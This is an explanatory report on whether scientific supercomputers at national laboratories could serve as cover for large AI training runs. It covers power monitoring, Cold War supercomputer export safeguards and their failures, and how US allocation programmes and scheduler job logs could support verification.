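# Scientific supercomputers at national laboratories as cover for large AI training runs

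## The machines, their power use and the question of cover

Governments pay for a small number of very large computers on which scientists simulate the climate, new materials, fusion plasmas and nuclear weapons. Specialists call the biggest leadership-class supercomputers, meaning machines that can put most of their processors to work on a single scientific problem. National laboratories and state computing centres run them, and the five fastest draw 16 to 42 megawatts at full speed. The processors in these supercomputers can also train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some centres openly use them for this.

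That second use matters to people who study how governments might limit the training of very powerful models or require developers to report it. One of their proposals is to monitor electricity use, because a large training run consumes a lot of power. A supercomputer with a known scientific purpose makes this harder, because its operator has a believable explanation for the load and could keep giving it while the machine ran something else. The declared workload, meaning what the operator says the machine is running, would then be cover for the program actually using the electricity.

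### Who runs the machines, and how projects share them

The US Department of Energy owns three of the five fastest machines. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, belongs to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne in Illinois, come under the department's Office of Science and also serve outside researchers. Slides from the *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025), an event at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, list the buyers of Germany's JUPITER as the European Union's supercomputing body EuroHPC, the German federal research ministry and a ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. China's LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. These arrangements probably affect how easily anyone could hide a program,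 because a centre with three public funders and many outside users has more people who would notice missing computing time than a weapons laboratory does.

Each machine is a collection of several thousand servers, or nodes, on a fast internal network. Glenn Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 11,136 nodes in that machine, each with four AMD processors. Very few programs need all the nodes at once, so the centre divides the machine by time and by node. A project first applies for an allocation, an award of computing time that most centres measure in node-hours (one node for one hour). Its members then submit jobs, each consisting of a program and a request for a number of nodes for a set time. A scheduler queues the jobs, starts each one when enough nodes are free, and deducts the time used from the project's allocation. Centres usually cap the length of a single job, so a computation that lasts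 for weeks runs as a chain of jobs, each resuming from the saved state of the one before.

The scheduler also keeps a job log that records each program's user, project, size, start time and duration. These records could interest an inspector because a long run on much of the machine would be hard to hide in them. El Capitan, for example, offers about 97.5 million node-hours a year. A program that held half its nodes for thirty days would use 4 million of them, or roughly 4 percent of the year's supply.

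### Simulation and training

A simulation advances a physical model through time. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells, each with its own temperature, pressure and flow. The program applies the equations of physics to the state of every cell at one moment to compute the state a few minutes later, then repeats. If u is the state of the whole grid and F stands for the equations, each step has the form u(t + Δt) = F(u(t)). Each processor computes one patch of the grid and exchanges values along the edges with the processors computing the neighbouring patches. With a ten-minute step, a simulated century takes about 5.3 million steps.

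A training run uses data to set an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A large model has many billions of them. The program gives the model a batch of examples and measures the loss, which is how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. It then works out how the loss would change with each parameter and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the full set of parameters, L is the loss and η sets the size of the shift. Real runs use refinements of this rule. The processors split up the batch, the model, or both, and have to pool their results for each update. A run over ten trillion fragments of text in batches of ten million would take a million updates.

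A long simulation and a long AI training run both occupy thousands of processors for weeks, for much the same reason. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so only the work within a step can be divided among processors. Users therefore take as many nodes as the problem can keep busy and hold them, with pauses, until the last step. The two may look the same to someone who can see only a monthly electricity total.

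Simulations and training runs differ more in the computation itself. Simulations mostly use double precision, arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training tolerates much lower precision, so it typically runs in mixed precision, with most of the arithmetic done in 16 bits or fewer. It also spends much of its time multiplying large matrices, while many simulations spend more of their time waiting for data from memory.

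### The five exascale machines

An exascale computer can do at least 10^18 double-precision calculations a second (one exaflop/s). Five machines have reached this speed on the public TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993. The latest edition, published on 16 November 2026, shows no change in the top ten since June (TOP500, 2026). The figures below come from the June edition, TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which gives power and both speeds for all five machines.

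| Machine | Country | Operator | Measured power (MW) | Double-precision speed, HPL (exaflop/s) | Mixed-precision speed, HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | 42.2 | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | United States | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 29.7 | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | United States | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 24.6 | 1.353 | 11.4 |
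| Aurora | United States | Argonne National Laboratory | 38.7 | 1.012 | 11.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | 15.8 | 1.000 | 7.92 |

All of these are benchmark results. High Performance Linpack, or HPL, times a machine while it solves one very large set of linear equations in double precision. HPL-MxP sets a similar problem but allows lower-precision numbers. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) explains that the program factorizes the matrix, which is most of the work, at lower precision and then corrects the answer by repeated refinement. The HPL-MxP score is the closest measure of AI capacity in the table, because training also relies on low-precision matrix arithmetic, but it is still only a rough guide to training speed. The slides on JUPITER list more than 40 exaflop/s for the machine in 8-bit arithmetic, five times its HPL-MxP score and forty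 times its HPL score.

A machine's place on the list is thus a poor guide to what it could do for AI. LineShine, which has no separate low-precision accelerators, is only 3.6 times as fast in mixed precision as in double precision. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's AI processors, ranked 21st in June with 0.135 exaflop/s in double precision, but it is 24 times as fast in mixed precision. It scored 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, more than 40 percent of LineShine's score, although it has only about 6 percent of LineShine's double-precision speed.

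The power figures need similar care because they describe a machine under a very demanding load for a short time. El Capitan's first record run, in November 2024, took 6,306 seconds, or an hour and three quarters. Lockwood puts the machine's peak at 34.8 megawatts, compared with about 30 during the benchmark. TOP500 publishes one power figure for each machine. It doesn't give idle draw or a yearly average, which is what an electricity bill would reflect. Measurement quality also varies. TOP500's entry for LineShine and its *JUPITER Booster* page list level 1, the least demanding of the project's three grades, which lets an operator meter part of a machine and scale up the result. TOP500's *Frontier* page lists level 2.

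Everyday science doesn't resemble HPL either. Another benchmark, HPCG, imitates the irregular, memory-bound arithmetic of many real simulations. LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s on HPCG (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s), about 1 percent of its HPL speed. El Capitan and Frontier also reach about 1 percent, and Aurora roughly half that. So a laboratory can keep a machine busy with legitimate science all month and still complete far fewer calculations than an inspector would estimate by multiplying its HPL speed by the hours in the month.

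### Why electricity was proposed as evidence, and where it fails

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods countries might use to detect two violations of an AI agreement: unauthorized data centres and training runs above a permitted size. The size of a run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. Energy monitoring is one of the methods that don't need the suspected country's permission. A government might obtain grid data through espionage, or use devices that measure activity on the grid. The paper cites a precedent from economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to judge whether officials exaggerated the growth.

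Computation takes energy, so an outsider who knows how much energy a site received and how many operations its processors perform per unit of energy can multiply the two to estimate how many operations the site could have carried out. If the estimate exceeds the permitted size of a training run, the site deserves a closer look. Wasil and colleagues concede that such measurements are coarse and might reveal only large violations.

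Electricity use gives only a coarse estimate of computation. Dividing the mixed-precision speeds in the table by power yields about 0.56 exaflop/s per megawatt for El Capitan at Livermore and 0.19 for LineShine in Shenzhen. (These ratios are rough because the operators reported power for the double-precision benchmark.) The same amount of electricity could therefore support about three times as much low-precision arithmetic on El Capitan as on LineShine. An outsider needs to know the hardware to make an estimate, and even then the result is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of the arithmetic actually done.

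A supercomputer at a national laboratory complicates the second step, in which an inspector judges how much likelier the observed load would be if the site were training a model than if it were not. If a windowless building with no stated purpose began to draw 30 megawatts, few innocent activities would explain it, so the load would be strong evidence. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts under any heavy workload, so the load is almost equally likely either way and is very weak evidence. Wasil and colleagues raise the general problem that a country could disguise a data centre as some other high-energy facility, such as a power plant. A scientific supercomputer would need less disguise because it is openly a large computer.

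A known site also helps an inspector, because its location, processors and approximate maximum power are public. Stockpile simulations could provide cover for a training run on El Capitan itself, but they would not explain a load at Livermore's computing centre far above what its declared machines can draw.

"Science" has also become a looser description of what these machines do. *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (insideHPC, 2025) quotes a speaker at the German machine's inauguration in September 2025 who named AI model training before scientific simulation among its uses. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* lists LineShine's applications as atmospheric and ocean science, engineering, materials, drug discovery, "scientific AI" and large-model inference (running models that have already been trained). An operator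 that openly runs an AI programme could admit to training small models and not disclose a large one, so an inspector would have to establish the size of a run as well as its existence.

There appears to be no publicly known case of a national laboratory hiding AI training behind declared scientific work, and Wasil and colleagues cite none, so the concern is hypothetical. The lack of cases is weak reassurance because no treaty yet caps the size of training runs, which leaves a laboratory little to gain from concealing one. Laboratories may behave differently under a cap.

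### What would decide the matter

How much cover these machines could give depends on three questions. The first is whether the machine is large enough, and if it isn't, the other two matter little. A limit would presumably apply only to very big runs, and a supercomputer that needed years to complete one would be a bad place to hide it. National laboratories also hold a modest part of the world's AI hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Russian magazine Открытые системы in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). But a forbidden run would need only one machine, and that share doesn't show how large any single machine is.

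Even if a machine is large enough for a large AI training run, it might be possible to tell training from simulation without reading the program. The two differ in precision, memory use and communication, and these differences might leave traces in the machine's second-to-second power draw or in the traffic on its internal network. Inferring the kind of program from such measurements is called workload classification. It would have to work on real laboratory machines, where many jobs run side by side and some of the legitimate ones are themselves AI, even if the operator tried to defeat it.

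Allocations and job logs provide far more detail about a machine's work than an electricity meter can, but they may not be reliable, because the operator under suspicion keeps them. A verifier, the outside party checking the declared workload, would have to compare them with evidence that is harder to fake all at once. For instance, if a log assigned 4 million node-hours to a climate project, the project should have climate scientists, stored output and eventually papers to match.

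## 1980s to 1999: Weather computers sold under export licence, and what checks on them could prove

The nearest precedent for checking a supercomputer's declared workload comes from US supercomputer exports in the late Cold War and the 1990s. US companies sold machines to foreign weather services and universities, and US officials feared that the buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons. The fear was reasonable because weather models and weapons models are both step-by-step simulations, so a computer that runs one well will usually run the other. Officials therefore could not use the hardware to decide whether to believe a buyer.

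The United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, agreed on a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan in 1984. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes it as a set of informal guidelines under which a working group led by the US Commerce Department negotiated terms with manufacturers. By the early 1990s it had become a regulation covering machines rated at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit export rules used to measure computers) or more. Goodman, Levin and colleagues, in *High-Performance Computing*, a 1994 paper by American and Russian specialists, divide the plan's measures into "hard" controls, which make misuse difficult, and "soft" controls, which detect it. The hard controls kept certain nationals away from the machine, restricted passwords, limited which programs could run, and banned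 network connections and remote terminals. The soft controls required someone to keep the usage logs secure, inspect them daily, and record how each program used the processors and storage.

### India's monsoon computer

In December 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that American and Indian negotiators had tentatively agreed on safeguards after a year of deadlock. India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers needed more than 150 hours, by which time over half of the ten days had passed. The two governments kept the terms secret, but observers believed Washington had dropped its demands that Americans operate the machine and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty.

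President Ronald Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi in March 1987 that the safeguards were a satisfactory basis for the sale, and the two governments signed on 9 October. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and quoted the declared use as "monsoon research and other agricultural research activities". India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but had to accept the single-processor X-MP/14. The minister K. Natwar Singh told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the processors were identical and that Washington would not release the larger model. Selling a smaller computer was itself a safeguard, and it worked without anyone having to read a log. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) says the machine was dedicated on 25 March 1989.

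Later accounts describe tight American control. The meteorologist Jagadish Shukla, who set up the forecasting work, recalled in a talk covered in ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* that high fences and guards with rifles protected the building, and that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the machine room. Shukla, then a scientist at NASA, was the only person of Indian origin with access. Geospatial World mentions a "US-appointed gatekeeper" who watched who came in and what they were processing, which in effect prevented the Indian space agency from using the machine for its radar images. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) adds that direct US security lasted until 1994 and that Washington barred space and nuclear research. These accounts describe stricter controls than the Monitor expected in 1986. The Monitor's sources may have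 been wrong, or the final agreements may have restored some of the American demands.

Complaints about the controls provide some evidence that they had an effect. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had asked to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reports that Cray cited this story as proof that its safeguards worked. The proof is weak because the account is second-hand, Cray had a commercial interest in it, and the engineers seem to have asked openly. It would have been much harder to stop a weather scientist with a valid account from submitting a missile calculation as a monsoon study.

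By then Cray had built another machine, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The US government argued for two years over how to keep it from being used for weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. India had meanwhile spent $10 million, the price of the Cray, on developing a supercomputer called Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Martin and Raghuram report that the country's main nuclear research centre and a defence research body also built their own machines, because the United States had blocked the use of Crays in their fields. The United States had no say over any of these Indian machines.

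### Permitted work that resembled forbidden work

In November 1994 the United States approved a Cray for a network linking Israel's leading universities. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that opposed such exports, says several of the universities were known to be working on nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Cray promised that its staff would have access to the computer at all times, but admitted that they would not watch it constantly and could not disable it. A spokesman said that if anyone ran a large calculation that looked suspicious, the US government would know and could ask the Israeli government for a copy.

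A US official who opposed the sale called the licence conditions "just a fig leaf". The licence let Israel design aircraft on the machine, and the official argued that even an expert would find it almost impossible to distinguish the airflow calculations from missile work with enough confidence to support a diplomatic protest. Any verifier would face the same demanding standard. An inspector can ask more questions on suspicion of a false declaration, but a government that accuses another of cheating needs evidence that third parties will accept.

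The Energy Department drew a different lesson from the same case and voted to approve the Cray but refuse several smaller computers. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on bombs would be less likely to be caught using a small machine in their own building than using the Cray at an open centre. This argument applies less well to a large training run today, which would not fit on a small machine.

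In October 1995, experts from five federal agencies rejected the sale of a Cray for codebreaking at a secret Israeli military site because they could not verify its use there. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, a Cray official said the machine was "going into a black hole". Officials then approved the sale under new rules that no longer required a security plan for computers below 7,000 MTOPS, although the site was no more accessible than before. Nuclear weapons laboratories would pose the same problem for a verifier, since their most important simulations are secret for legitimate reasons.

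### The Russian laboratories and a false declaration

From January 1996, US companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia and China without a licence. For military or weapons-related buyers, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS. The exporter decided which kind of buyer it had, so the legality of an unlicensed sale between the two limits depended on who the customer was and what the customer said.

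In February 1997, by Johnston's account, Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had acquired several computers from Silicon Graphics, the American company that had recently bought Cray. They were rated at about 4,500 MTOPS and going to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told the company that the machines were "for environmental science". The laboratory had used its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, and McCracken said the company had been naive not to recognize it.

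This sale is the clearest documented case of science being used to hide a supercomputer's real purpose, and a modest effort would have exposed it. The Commerce Department's own 1995 directory of Russian defence organizations listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's website described the same work. Nobody at the company made the connection, and no US inspection uncovered the sale. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, told Congress that Americans would probably not have known about the computers if Mikhailov hadn't boasted of them to the press.

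IBM's case ended in court, where its subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty on 31 July 1998 to 17 counts of breaking export laws and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The administration had already turned down IBM's application to sell a supercomputer to the same ministry. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that 17 computers were illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory was Arzamas-16, where one of Goodman's Russian co-authors on the 1994 paper about cooperative safeguards had headed computational mathematics. GAO's short account doesn't mention a declared use for the computers.

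### What a visit could establish

The government's main check after a sale was a post-shipment verification, in which officials, usually from the embassy, visited the site to confirm that the computer was there. GAO concluded that these visits could detect whether a computer had been moved but not whether it was being misused. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories, which ran some of the largest computers in the world, told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used and that the visiting officials could not tell, partly because they had no computer training.

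GAO thought experts could work out what a machine had been doing from its internal data, though this would be expensive and intrusive and would require sophisticated analysis. Export licences could already require inspection of logs and outputs, short-notice visits and remote electronic monitoring, but in practice the Commerce Department did none of these. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did, and that monitoring was ultimately the exporter's responsibility. Verification therefore failed partly for lack of effort, and the record of the 1990s is weak evidence of what determined inspectors could have found.

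A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, also concluded in 1999 that a visit to a site in China could verify a computer's location but not its use. China had refused all visits until June 1998, when it made an agreement with Washington. Under that agreement, American requests for a check were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and US officials could attend only by invitation. The arrangement covered each machine for only six months after it arrived. By mid-November 1998 the two sides had completed one check. The committee estimated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996.

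The committee also described how a false declaration could pass through a middleman. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a scientific institute in China, but before delivery the machine went to a technical institute in Changsha, supposedly for education and research. China's trade ministry later said that no such institute existed and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. Sun recovered the computer in November 1997, after a Commerce Department official asked the embassy in Beijing to look into the buyer. This inquiry into the buyer's identity succeeded without anyone having to examine the computer's programs.

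The committee went further and judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, though it conceded that it had limited information on China's military use of them. Such a judgment on limited information is to be expected when nobody can check how the computers are used. Suspicion persists because the buyer cannot dispel it, even if the declared use is true.

### Reading the logs in Beijing

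China's weather service attracted the same suspicion as India's. Time reported that President George H. W. Bush, five days before he left office in January 1993, overrode the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to approve the sale of a Cray M92 to China, which said it would use the machine only for weather forecasting. The best account of day-to-day monitoring concerns a later IBM machine at the China Meteorological Administration in Beijing. Its Power7 processors first went on sale in 2010, so the monitoring dates from the early 2010s, more than a decade after the other cases.

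Zaphiris Christidis went to China for IBM to tune weather programs on the company's supercomputers. He told The Next Platform, a trade publication, in about 2015 that the US government would license the newest and fastest machine only if an American citizen checked its logs, and that the job fell to him. He became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman". Each time a program ran, the system wrote a log entry that included how long the job had taken and the name of the program file. Every three months Christidis compiled statistics from these entries by user and application, sorted the programs into categories, and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Embassy staff visited from time to time, and someone from the Defense Department occasionally came to ask what he thought the machine was doing.

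Christidis himself pointed out that nobody was going to name a file "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe". Whoever installs a program chooses its name and can change it in seconds. Even an accurate name identifies only the program, and a general code for fluid flow can model wind over a mountain range or air around a missile, depending on the input. Goodman and colleagues had already written in 1994 that logs can show who ran which program, for how long and with what pattern of resource use, but that this isn't enough to identify the problem the program was solving.

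The sorting probably worked better than that limitation implies, because Christidis knew what to expect. He had tuned the weather programs himself, and he said he had the keys to everything and logs from everywhere. A forecasting service also runs the same few models at fixed hours every day, so a large job outside that routine would have stood out whatever it was called. Hiding one would have meant disguising its length, size and timing as well as its name, or taking computer time from forecasts that people were waiting for. A research laboratory has no such routine, because its users constantly change their programs and start new projects.

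He never found anything suspicious. His account carries some weight, but it is one man's recollection, and his employer depended on the licence. US regulations of the late 1990s allowed officials to require a quarterly audit by an independent consultant, which an IBM employee was not. More basically, The Next Platform argues that a Chinese government wanting to run secret work would be unlikely to choose an American machine with an American reading the logs. The clean reports are therefore good evidence about that computer, but they show almost nothing about what China was computing elsewhere.

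### Safeguards inside the machine

In the mid-1990s, developers in the United States were working on ways for the computer itself to enforce more of the limits on its use. One was a modified version of Unix that would run only programs on an approved list. It suited buyers with a settled set of programs, such as weather centres, car makers and banks. The list would stop an engineer from installing a weapons code, but would not by itself prevent anyone from running an approved program on unusual data.

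Another was a sealed recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box. It might have used write-once optical discs, so that an operator could not alter the record of what had run, as a machine's administrator can with ordinary logs. Somebody would still have had to interpret the record, and a large computer produces far more entries than a person can study. Developers were therefore also writing auditing tools that used fixed rules or pattern recognition to search activity logs for the few incidents that deserved an expert's attention.

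The most coercive idea was "meltdown" software, which would make the computer stop working unless the manufacturer updated the software at set intervals. Unlike the other devices, it revealed nothing about how the computer was used, but it gave the seller a way to punish a buyer who broke the terms or shut out inspectors.

Developers expected to begin testing the devices within two years. Officials thought them feasible but doubted that they would succeed soon or that buyers would widely adopt them. Nobody had shown that any device was at once cheap, sensitive enough to detect most illegal activity, and hard for a determined adversary to evade. The auditing tools looked the most promising. Yet Christidis was still sorting programs into categories about fifteen years later, which suggests that automation had not replaced the expert reader, at least in Beijing.

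### Whether the controls were worth having

Manufacturers complained that the controls lost them sales and did little to keep the technology from anyone. Johnston cites an estimate by the Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the restrictions on high-performance computers. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the second Indian sale a "horror story" that had damaged trade and nonproliferation. Cray's representative told Auerbach that the government had "essentially created competition" for the company, since Param was now on sale abroad for $350,000.

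William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a U.S. Senate hearing in June 1997 that fully effective control would mean licensing even the computers in a senator's office (*Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls*, 1997). He said the rules had treated a 195-MTOPS computer as a supercomputer in 1992, but five years later shops were selling faster personal computers for less than $2,000. Buyers could also link many ordinary machines together or add processors to one they already had.

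The critics thought delay was worthwhile. Milhollin believed India's need to build its own machine vindicated them. "Just because somebody can make a pistol", he argued, was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. According to Johnston, others argued that the long wait for a licence had delayed India's covert weapons development. The critics objected most to the 1996 rules, which left the seller to decide whether the customer was honest. Congress partly agreed. A law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia, China and India, and it required a visit after each delivery.

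GAO's evidence supported the critics on one important point. It found that those countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that the 1995 Stanford University study behind the looser rules had given no empirical support for its claim that exports of such machines could not be controlled. (Goodman was the study's lead author.) But Reinsch was right about where the technology was heading, as India had already shown. Its homemade machines were awkward substitutes. An engineer who had helped move the weather centre's forecasting program to Param said it gave inexact results and unstable performance. Param's developers disputed this, and he had since gone to work for Silicon Graphics. Still, the machines were good enough for India's strategic laboratories to use, and no foreigner could inspect them.

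### Access and the seller's leverage

Hidden AI training would be technically easier to detect than the weapons calculations these officials were looking for. Those calculations closely resembled the permitted work, and useful ones could be small; GAO notes that ordinary personal computers were adequate for simple weapon designs. AI training differs more from simulation, and a run big enough to matter would be hard to miss in the records. Someone sorting job logs as Christidis did could ignore thousands of small entries and check the few projects that had used millions of node-hours. Modern logs contain the same basic fields, and users still choose the names of their programs.

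Getting to see the logs would be much harder. Christidis had the keys because China wanted the computer and could not get it otherwise. The early machines also needed long-term support from the manufacturer, which, as Johnston points out, made covert use difficult. Goodman and colleagues proposed using that dependence to encourage compliance. A Russian centre would start with a small machine under joint supervision and receive more processors, memory and software each year if it had kept to the agreement.

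This leverage was fading by 1998, when China had hundreds of American computers and agreed only to visits by its own ministry. It shrank further when the United States later cut several Chinese centres off from American chips, since a buyer that expects no more deliveries has little reason to admit the seller's inspectors. A foreign verifier lacks this leverage over a machine that a government has built at home, such as El Capitan in the United States or LineShine in China. It has no staff in the machine room and no upgrades to withhold, so it would need the host government's consent to see any of the log.

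## 2000s to 2024: How laboratories account for computing time and detect misuse

Open laboratories, which do unclassified work for outside users, keep two kinds of record that a verifier could start from. Allocation records show whom the laboratory promised computing time, how much, and for what purpose. Job logs show which programs ran. Laboratories publish much of their allocation records but only occasional samples of their logs, so an outsider can usually find out what a machine was meant to be used for but not which programs it ran.

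### How scientists win time on the American machines

Three programmes allocate computing time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a yearly competition open to researchers in any country, allocates up to 60 percent of the available time. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) favours work close to the Energy Department's own mission and can allocate up to 30 percent. The directors of the two computing centres allocate the remaining time, roughly 10 percent, at their discretion.

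At INCITE, panels of scientists judge each proposal's merit, and computing specialists judge whether the team's program can use such a large machine efficiently. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) count 142 proposals, 109 reviewers and 75 successful projects for 2026 in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*. Under the programme's policy (INCITE, 2024), every proposal has one primary and two secondary reviewers, all anonymous. Typically 10 to 15 percent of the reviewers work outside the United States. The final choice belongs to a committee of the centres' directors, their science directors, the programme manager and senior managers, subject to the Energy Department's approval. The operator therefore makes the decision after several outsiders have read what each large project intends to do.

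The Energy Department controls ALCC more closely. Outside scientists and computing experts review the proposals, and according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*, a group of department officials then makes the selection.

| Programme | Share of available time | Who makes the final choice | Frontier node-hours | Usual size of an award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Managers of the two centres | 37 million (2026) | Median 700,000 |
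| ALCC | 10–30% | Energy Department officials | 20 million (2026–27, estimated) | Small to medium |
| Directors' discretionary | About 10% | Centre directors | About 6 million (calculated from INCITE's share) | Under 75,000 |

Discretionary time gets the least outside scrutiny. Scientists mostly use it to test programs before applying for a bigger award, and they can request it at any time of year. At Oak Ridge, a laboratory council and internal referees review the requests, according to slides by Budiardja. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) lists proprietary projects among the uses of Argonne's discretionary pool. Such pools can also grow well beyond a tenth of computing time. ALCF, Argonne's computing centre, reported that discretionary projects on Polaris, one of its smaller machines, received 966,200 node-hours in 2024, or 23 percent of the time the three programmes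 used. OLCF, the equivalent centre at Oak Ridge, gave its director's programme about 20 percent in 2021. An operator who wanted to start a large project without showing a proposal to outsiders would probably use this route, though an award of millions of node-hours would stand out among hundreds of small ones.

High demand also makes misuse harder to detect. Scientists requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026, more than twice what INCITE could allocate, and reviewers rated 88 percent of all proposals as deserving. If a centre quietly held back a few million node-hours, a handful of good proposals that might have succeeded would fail. The applicants would have no reason for suspicion, since good proposals fail every year.

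### What the award lists contain

INCITE publishes a one-page fact sheet for each winning project, with its title, investigators, field, machine, node-hours and a summary. Some summaries are specific enough to check. INCITE (2026) lists an award of 510,000 node-hours on Aurora to the astronomer Daniel Eisenstein's team for a simulation of 35 trillion particles and 200 smaller simulations. Other astronomers will use the data to interpret sky surveys, so people would ask where it was if it never appeared.

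Other summaries are consistent with almost any mixture of simulation and training. A chemistry project with 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora will run quantum simulations of RNA and then use the results to train an AI model called FeNNix-Bio. The fact sheet doesn't say how the time is divided between simulation and training. It also names Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as the leader, while the announcement by OLCF (2026) credits what is evidently the same award to Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals. The project may have changed leaders, which the rules allow. Honest public records contain discrepancies like this one, and a verifier who treated each as evidence of cheating would waste a lot of time.

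INCITE keeps its most useful document, the proposal, private. Applicants have to state how many runs they plan, on how many nodes and for how many hours, and tie the runs to milestones. ALCC asks for much the same, including a description of the program, the nodes per run and the expected running time, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. These plans declare workloads in nearly the form an arms-control inspector would want. But INCITE promises not to release any part of a proposal without the lead investigator's permission, and the fact sheets omit the run plans. It doesn't publish the regular progress reports with the awards either. Under a verification agreement, inspectors could learn a lot from these documents without asking scientists to write anything new.

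A project may use more or less computing time than it was awarded. INCITE projects that exhaust their hours may keep submitting jobs at lower priority, while projects that use their time too slowly can lose some of it. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that has used less than a quarter of its award by 1 March 2027 will lose half of what remains. A team with a million node-hours that had used only 200,000 would therefore lose 400,000. Emergencies can change allocations even faster. Parete-Koon (2021) records that ALCC supplied 2.3 million node-hours on Oak Ridge's earlier machine, Summit, to 21 projects on COVID-19 in 2020. Those projects could not have been on a list of awards from the previous summer.

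The awards also leave a good part of each machine's time unassigned. Frontier's 9,856 nodes would provide 86 million node-hours if they all ran all year. INCITE's 37 million node-hours are 60 percent of the time available for awards, which puts the total at about 62 million. Maintenance, breakdowns and nodes left idle while the scheduler gathers enough for a large job probably explain most of the other 24 or 25 million. That gap is normal for a machine of this size, but it is far larger than any single award, and the award lists don't explain it. A verifier would need the job log to check whether those nodes were idle.

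In Europe, more parties share this accounting. The European Union's EuroHPC awards time through its own peer-reviewed competitions and publishes the winners, much as INCITE does. But EuroHPC controls only half of the computing time on LUMI, one of its machines in Finland. The countries that helped pay for LUMI control the other half in proportion to their contributions, and each has its own application process, so no single list shows all of the machine's use. However, a Finnish operator inventing projects would have to make them match the records of EuroHPC and several foreign agencies, whereas the American centres choose most of their own users.

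### A job log, field by field

Frontier uses a scheduler called Slurm, Aurora uses PBS and El Capitan uses Flux. Their records differ in format but contain similar information. The table below shows the main fields and what a month-long training run would probably leave in each.

| Field | Who supplies it | Likely trace of a month-long training run |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | Scheduler | A new number for every restart |
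| User and project | User, from the projects he or she belongs to | The same project throughout, under one or a few users |
| Job name | User | Anything the user chooses |
| Nodes | User asks, scheduler assigns | The same large number each time |
| Time limit | User, up to the centre's maximum | The maximum, again and again |
| Submission, start and end times | Scheduler | Jobs running almost back to back, day and night |
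| Final state | Scheduler | Many jobs that stop at the time limit, and some that crash when a node fails |
| Energy, where the centre records it | Sensors in the nodes | A high and similar figure for every node-hour |

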